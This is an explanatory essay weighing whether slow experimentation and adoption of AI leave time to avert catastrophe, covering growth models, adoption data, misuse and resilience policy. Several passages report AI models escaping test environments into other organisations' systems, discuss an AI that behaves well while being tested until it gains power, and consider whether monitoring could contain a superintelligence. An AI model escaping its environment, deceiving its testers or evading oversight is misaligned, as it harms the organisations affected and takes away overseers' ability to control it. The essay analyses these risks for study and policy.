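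Bayesian Investor's larger disagreement is about robots. Jones and Tonetti list tasks they expect people to do for at least several decades, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires, and expects the economy to grow at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Once no weak link depends on human labour, the elasticity between human and automated tasks no longer matters, and growth is limited by things like energy.

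That conclusion agrees with Jones and Tonetti's own model, in which growth explodes when machines take over the last tasks, so the dispute is mostly about when general-purpose robots will arrive. Bayesian Investor's case rests on the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, on recent progress in robot dexterity, and on the view that the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering. The step from computer tasks to physical ones is the weakest part of this case, because a program can practise on millions of copies of a coding problem at once, while robots wear out, need factories to build them and can hurt people. The argument that growth does not need certain kinds of care also does little to support the case. If people spend a growing share of their income on human nurses and teachers, slow progress in those jobs will hold back measured output even while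 factories multiply.

### Use and output in 2026

The number of people using AI has grown very quickly. In May 2026, 62 percent of Americans said they used generative AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concluded that people were adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix.

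Narayanan and Kapoor consider that comparison misleading. A social network is of little use until a user's friends join, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. They also noted that ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. ChatGPT's growth since then has weakened this last point but not their main one, which is about how much people use AI and what changes as a result.

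An August 2024 survey found that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This estimate amounts to assuming that people are 25 percent more productive while they use AI, since each end of the range is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours. On the same assumption, using AI for a fifth of all working hours would raise productivity by 5 percent. That would be large compared with the economy's usual gain of about 2 percent a year, but it would be a one-time gain unless the tools or the organisation of work kept improving.

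Companies have moved more slowly than individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of firms surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 used AI in at least one business function. These firms employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms were more likely to use AI. More than half of these firms used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing.

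The same survey contains some evidence for each side of the dispute about institutions. Workers used AI in 23 percent of firms, more than the 18 percent that used it in a business function, and some did so where their employer had not adopted it. AI Futures Project describes this kind of spread. But workers used AI mainly for writing, analysing documents and looking things up, and in 65 percent of the firms where they used it, they did so for three tasks or fewer. That looks more like the early electric factories, which used a new motor to turn the old shafts.

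Effects on output are harder to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but early and mixed evidence for the economy as a whole. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first saw no effect in the national statistics, but changed this view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. One revision is weak evidence, since productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

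The evidence on jobs is mixed as well. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Radiology shows the risk of inferring job losses from AI's capabilities. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Ten years later there are more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of the job can make the rest more valuable. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a self-driving car does the whole job.

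It is too early to tell from these figures whether the transformation will be slow or fast. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth should still be well under 2.5 percent in 2030. If the growth rate instead rose smoothly from 2 percent in 2026 to Bayesian Investor's 30 percent in 2040, it would reach about 4.3 percent in 2030 and keep doubling about every three and a half years. A recession or a boom could hide the difference for a year or two, but not for much longer. Data from the next decade would be far less useful for showing whether some tasks will always need people, because in the slower simulation, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never automates the last 3 percent of tasks grow at almost the same rate for 75 years.

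## What slow experiments and slow adoption mean for catastrophic risk

If AI takes decades to transform the economy, people may have that long to make it safe. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026) summarises a talk by Jones and Tonetti about their simulations of automation. It reports a delay of 75 years before explosive growth and suggests that humanity may therefore have time to deal with AI's existential risks, meaning human extinction or another disaster from which people could never recover.

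This hope depends on an argument with four steps:

1. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would need physical technology that does not exist yet.
2. Nobody can develop such technology without slow experiments.
3. The technology, or the AI itself, would have to spread widely before it could do enormous damage.
4. So people will see the danger coming and have time to respond.

The argument does not apply to a danger that needs neither new technology nor wide adoption. Slow experiments and slow adoption also give no protection if people have time to respond but don't use it.

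Narayanan and Kapoor defend something close to the third step. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. In their view, this gives people many chances to intervene and makes the speed of capability improvements less worrying. But they don't rely on slow adoption to prevent deliberate misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that an attacker can skip organisations' slow process for adopting technology. They think protection has to come from better defences.

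### Harm without new technology

Attacks on computer networks require no new physical technology, and attackers can test their methods quickly. In the three years or so that a late-stage clinical trial takes, a single machine can run more than 94 million computer tests if each takes one second. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got from test environments into other organisations' computer systems. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports a similar case at OpenAI.

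Some dangerous physical technologies also exist already, so an attacker would not have to discover anything. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a physical attack still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which an attacker cannot get just by asking a chatbot. So attackers have weak links too. Suppose a project has five steps and a beginner has an even chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. If AI made success certain at two of the steps, the chance would rise to 12.5 percent, which is four times as high, though the project would still usually fail.

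In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks in a real laboratory without human guidance. They randomly assigned some to use leading AI models and the rest to rely on the internet. AI made no significant difference to how many people completed a core set of the tasks. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so those filters cannot explain the result.

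This is good evidence that AI's knowledge of biology did not easily turn into laboratory skill. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much more capable. It was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. More than half the time, a trial with about 76 people in each group would miss an increase in the success rate from 10 to 20 percent. All the participants were beginners, so we can infer little from the result about how much AI would help a trained scientist.

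### Why weak links may speed up harm

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch because cold weather had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed joints in its booster rockets. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses the accident as an example of a weak link. The accident also shows how much damage one failure can do.

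Jones argues that weak links may slow the benefits of AI and speed up the risks. To get most of the benefits, people have to automate nearly every link in a chain of production, but an attacker only has to break one. One of his examples is a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. The blog Future Economist adds that harm can therefore begin while AI is still in limited use, long before most of the economic gains arrive.

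The constant-elasticity formula shows how unequal the two effects can be. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, each performed at a level of 1, and only one of them changes:

| Level of the changed task | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises without limit | approaches 1.11 | no ceiling |
| Stays at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falls to a tenth | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Falls to a hundredth | 0.09 | 0.83 |
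| Falls to zero | 0 | 0.81 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, perfecting one task raises output by at most 11 percent, while losing it completely reduces output to zero. If the elasticity is 2, other tasks can make up for most of the loss. So anyone who expects AI to enrich society slowly because tasks are hard to replace should also expect society to be fragile.

The damage also depends on how long the link stays broken. If one task fell to a tenth of its normal level, the economy would lose about 0.9 percent of its yearly output if repairs took a week, and about 24 percent if they took six months. People can usually find substitutes if they have enough time, which raises the elasticity. Jones's argument is therefore strongest for things that are hard to repair or replace, such as the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced computer chips, one of his examples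 of a weak link.

### How much experiments would delay an AI

Some catastrophes would require new technology, and the experiments needed to develop it would cause some delay. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Minds that thought a thousand times faster than ours would still have to wait for some results, so they would not produce technology a thousand times faster.

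But Yudkowsky and Soares think the delay would be much shorter than most people expect, because thinking can replace some experiments. Engineers test software constantly, since a failed test wastes almost no time or money. They can't do that with a space probe, so they plan it for years and equip it to run many different experiments by remote control. Engineers therefore rely on fewer tests when each one takes more time and money. For a mind that thought very fast, almost every physical test would be slow compared with thinking, so it would have a strong reason to plan in the same way.

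Space probes illustrate both this substitution and its limits. Engineers can plan a probe so carefully because they know the relevant physics and have tested similar parts on the ground. An AI developing a new kind of technology might have no such experience.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI could skip a test by building something that works whatever the test would have shown. They say that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that didn't, so the satellites did not depend on the theory being right. This works well when few questions remain open, but a design that depended on three unknown facts, each with ten possible values, would have to work in 1,000 cases.

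The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA, supports the claim that clever people can greatly reduce a bottleneck once they concentrate on it. Its planners expected it to take 15 years, but it finished two years early, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods. The project still took 13 years, partly because researchers had to develop those methods first.

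Yudkowsky and Soares argue convincingly that nobody should treat today's test times as fixed, but they don't show how short the delay from testing would be. Even a long delay helps only if people recognise the danger. If a harmful project looked like ordinary research, years of experiments might pass without anyone noticing the danger.

### Early adopters

The third step assumes that AI has to spread widely before it becomes dangerous. AI Futures Project's forecast requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt it. The group cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. These figures show that governments and armed forces are adopting AI without waiting for hospitals and factories to do so first, but they do not show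 that AI makes important military or political decisions.

The evidence for slow adoption comes mostly from civilian life. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that military AI is a concern but does not discuss it, so its examples from medicine and criminal justice are a poor guide to what armies will do. oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how slowly jobs will change by 2035, but considers this the wrong question about AI.

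Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to expect adoption to filter out dangerous systems. Organisations usually test a system on less important work before they trust it with more important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system that interpreted orders so literally would never get control of anything important.

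This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that misunderstands instructions. It works less well against misalignment (an AI acting against its developer's or user's intentions) if the AI can tell when people are testing it and behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can inspect a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

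AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and other controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts they would contain a superintelligence. It compares the problem to that of a spy agency, which needs secure computers but also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy. The disagreement therefore depends on how far AI can surpass the people and systems that supervise it. Slow adoption would give supervisors more time to improve, but it wouldn't guarantee they kept up.

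### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly propose resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They prefer this to nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that openly available models are at most months behind the best ones. If restrictions delay the spread of powerful AI by only a few months, governments need better defences anyway. A policy that relied entirely on restrictions could also fail all at once, for example if someone leaked a model or found a much cheaper way to train one.

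Resilience helps even when no one can predict where an attack will come from. Better security for a power grid protects it from a human criminal, a criminal with an AI, and an AI acting on its own. Checks on the sale of dangerous materials make sense whether or not AI increases the risk.

The history of computer security supports this case. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, software companies improved their products, paid people to report flaws and distributed fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools that anyone can download have long been able to find flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

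Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this transition was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down some of the biggest sites on the internet. They also say that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and that the American government has invested too little in resilience.

Their own account of slow adoption makes this a serious weakness. Slow adoption can help attackers, because defenders usually belong to organisations that adopt slowly. If criminals start using a new model within a week, and a hospital takes a year to install the defence that the same model makes possible, the hospital remains vulnerable for at least 51 weeks. Resilience also works best against damage that people can survive and repair. In Jones's terms, it shortens the time a link stays broken, which doesn't help if the link cannot be restored.

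Some measures that reduce one danger could also make another worse. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open release of models, partly because it gives more defenders access to AI, but acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend such measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. Most of their other proposals, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks, would be useful whichever side is right.

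### Whether people would use the time

Even if every delay in the argument is real, people still have to act. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that gradual progress is safer than a sudden jump because society has time to understand new dangers and coordinate a response. Researchers can also use one generation of AI to help make the next one safe. These are good reasons to prefer slow progress, but it could be safer than fast progress and still be dangerous.

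Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a very fast takeoff, a single careful developer might control the whole process. If progress is slow, many companies and governments will have powerful AI, so safety depends more on policy. AI Futures Project gives climate change and antibiotic resistance as examples of problems that developed over decades while people did too little.

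People could lose control in the same gradual way. If they handed a tenth of their remaining important decisions to AI each year, they would be making only about 12 percent of important decisions after twenty years. No single year would look like an emergency, and each transfer might save money.

Even if slow experiments and slow adoption hold back progress, it could still be too fast for governments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years and force people to make a series of hard-to-reverse decisions. If a century of progress took five years, a law that took three years to pass would arrive after sixty years' worth of change.

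Much of the current protection against catastrophe seems to come from the limited capability of AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. If their best guess is right, this protection will weaken as models improve, unless safeguards improve too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*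 (2026) also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Competition gives companies a reason to remove the slow steps that the reassuring argument relies on. If rivals release a better model every three months, a company that spends three extra months testing each model will stay one model behind. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes Nathan Calvin as saying that Anthropic's revised safety policy abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable.

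Competition can reward caution. The research organisation RAND argues that the value of AI to a country depends on its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so managing those risks well may become an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect countries to regulate against accidents, because each country suffers most of the damage from its own. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. This reasoning is weaker for a global catastrophe, since whoever takes the risk suffers only a small part of the harm.

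Jones makes the same point about AI companies and suggests taxing their chips to pay for safety work. He estimates the value of that work using the figure of about $10 million that American policymakers often assign to preventing one death. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or about 5 percent of national income each year for twenty years. Jones thinks it would be easy to justify spending at least $100 billion a year in the United States, which is a third of 1 percent of national income. The 5 percent figure assumes that the spending would remove the risk, and nobody knows how much it would reduce it.
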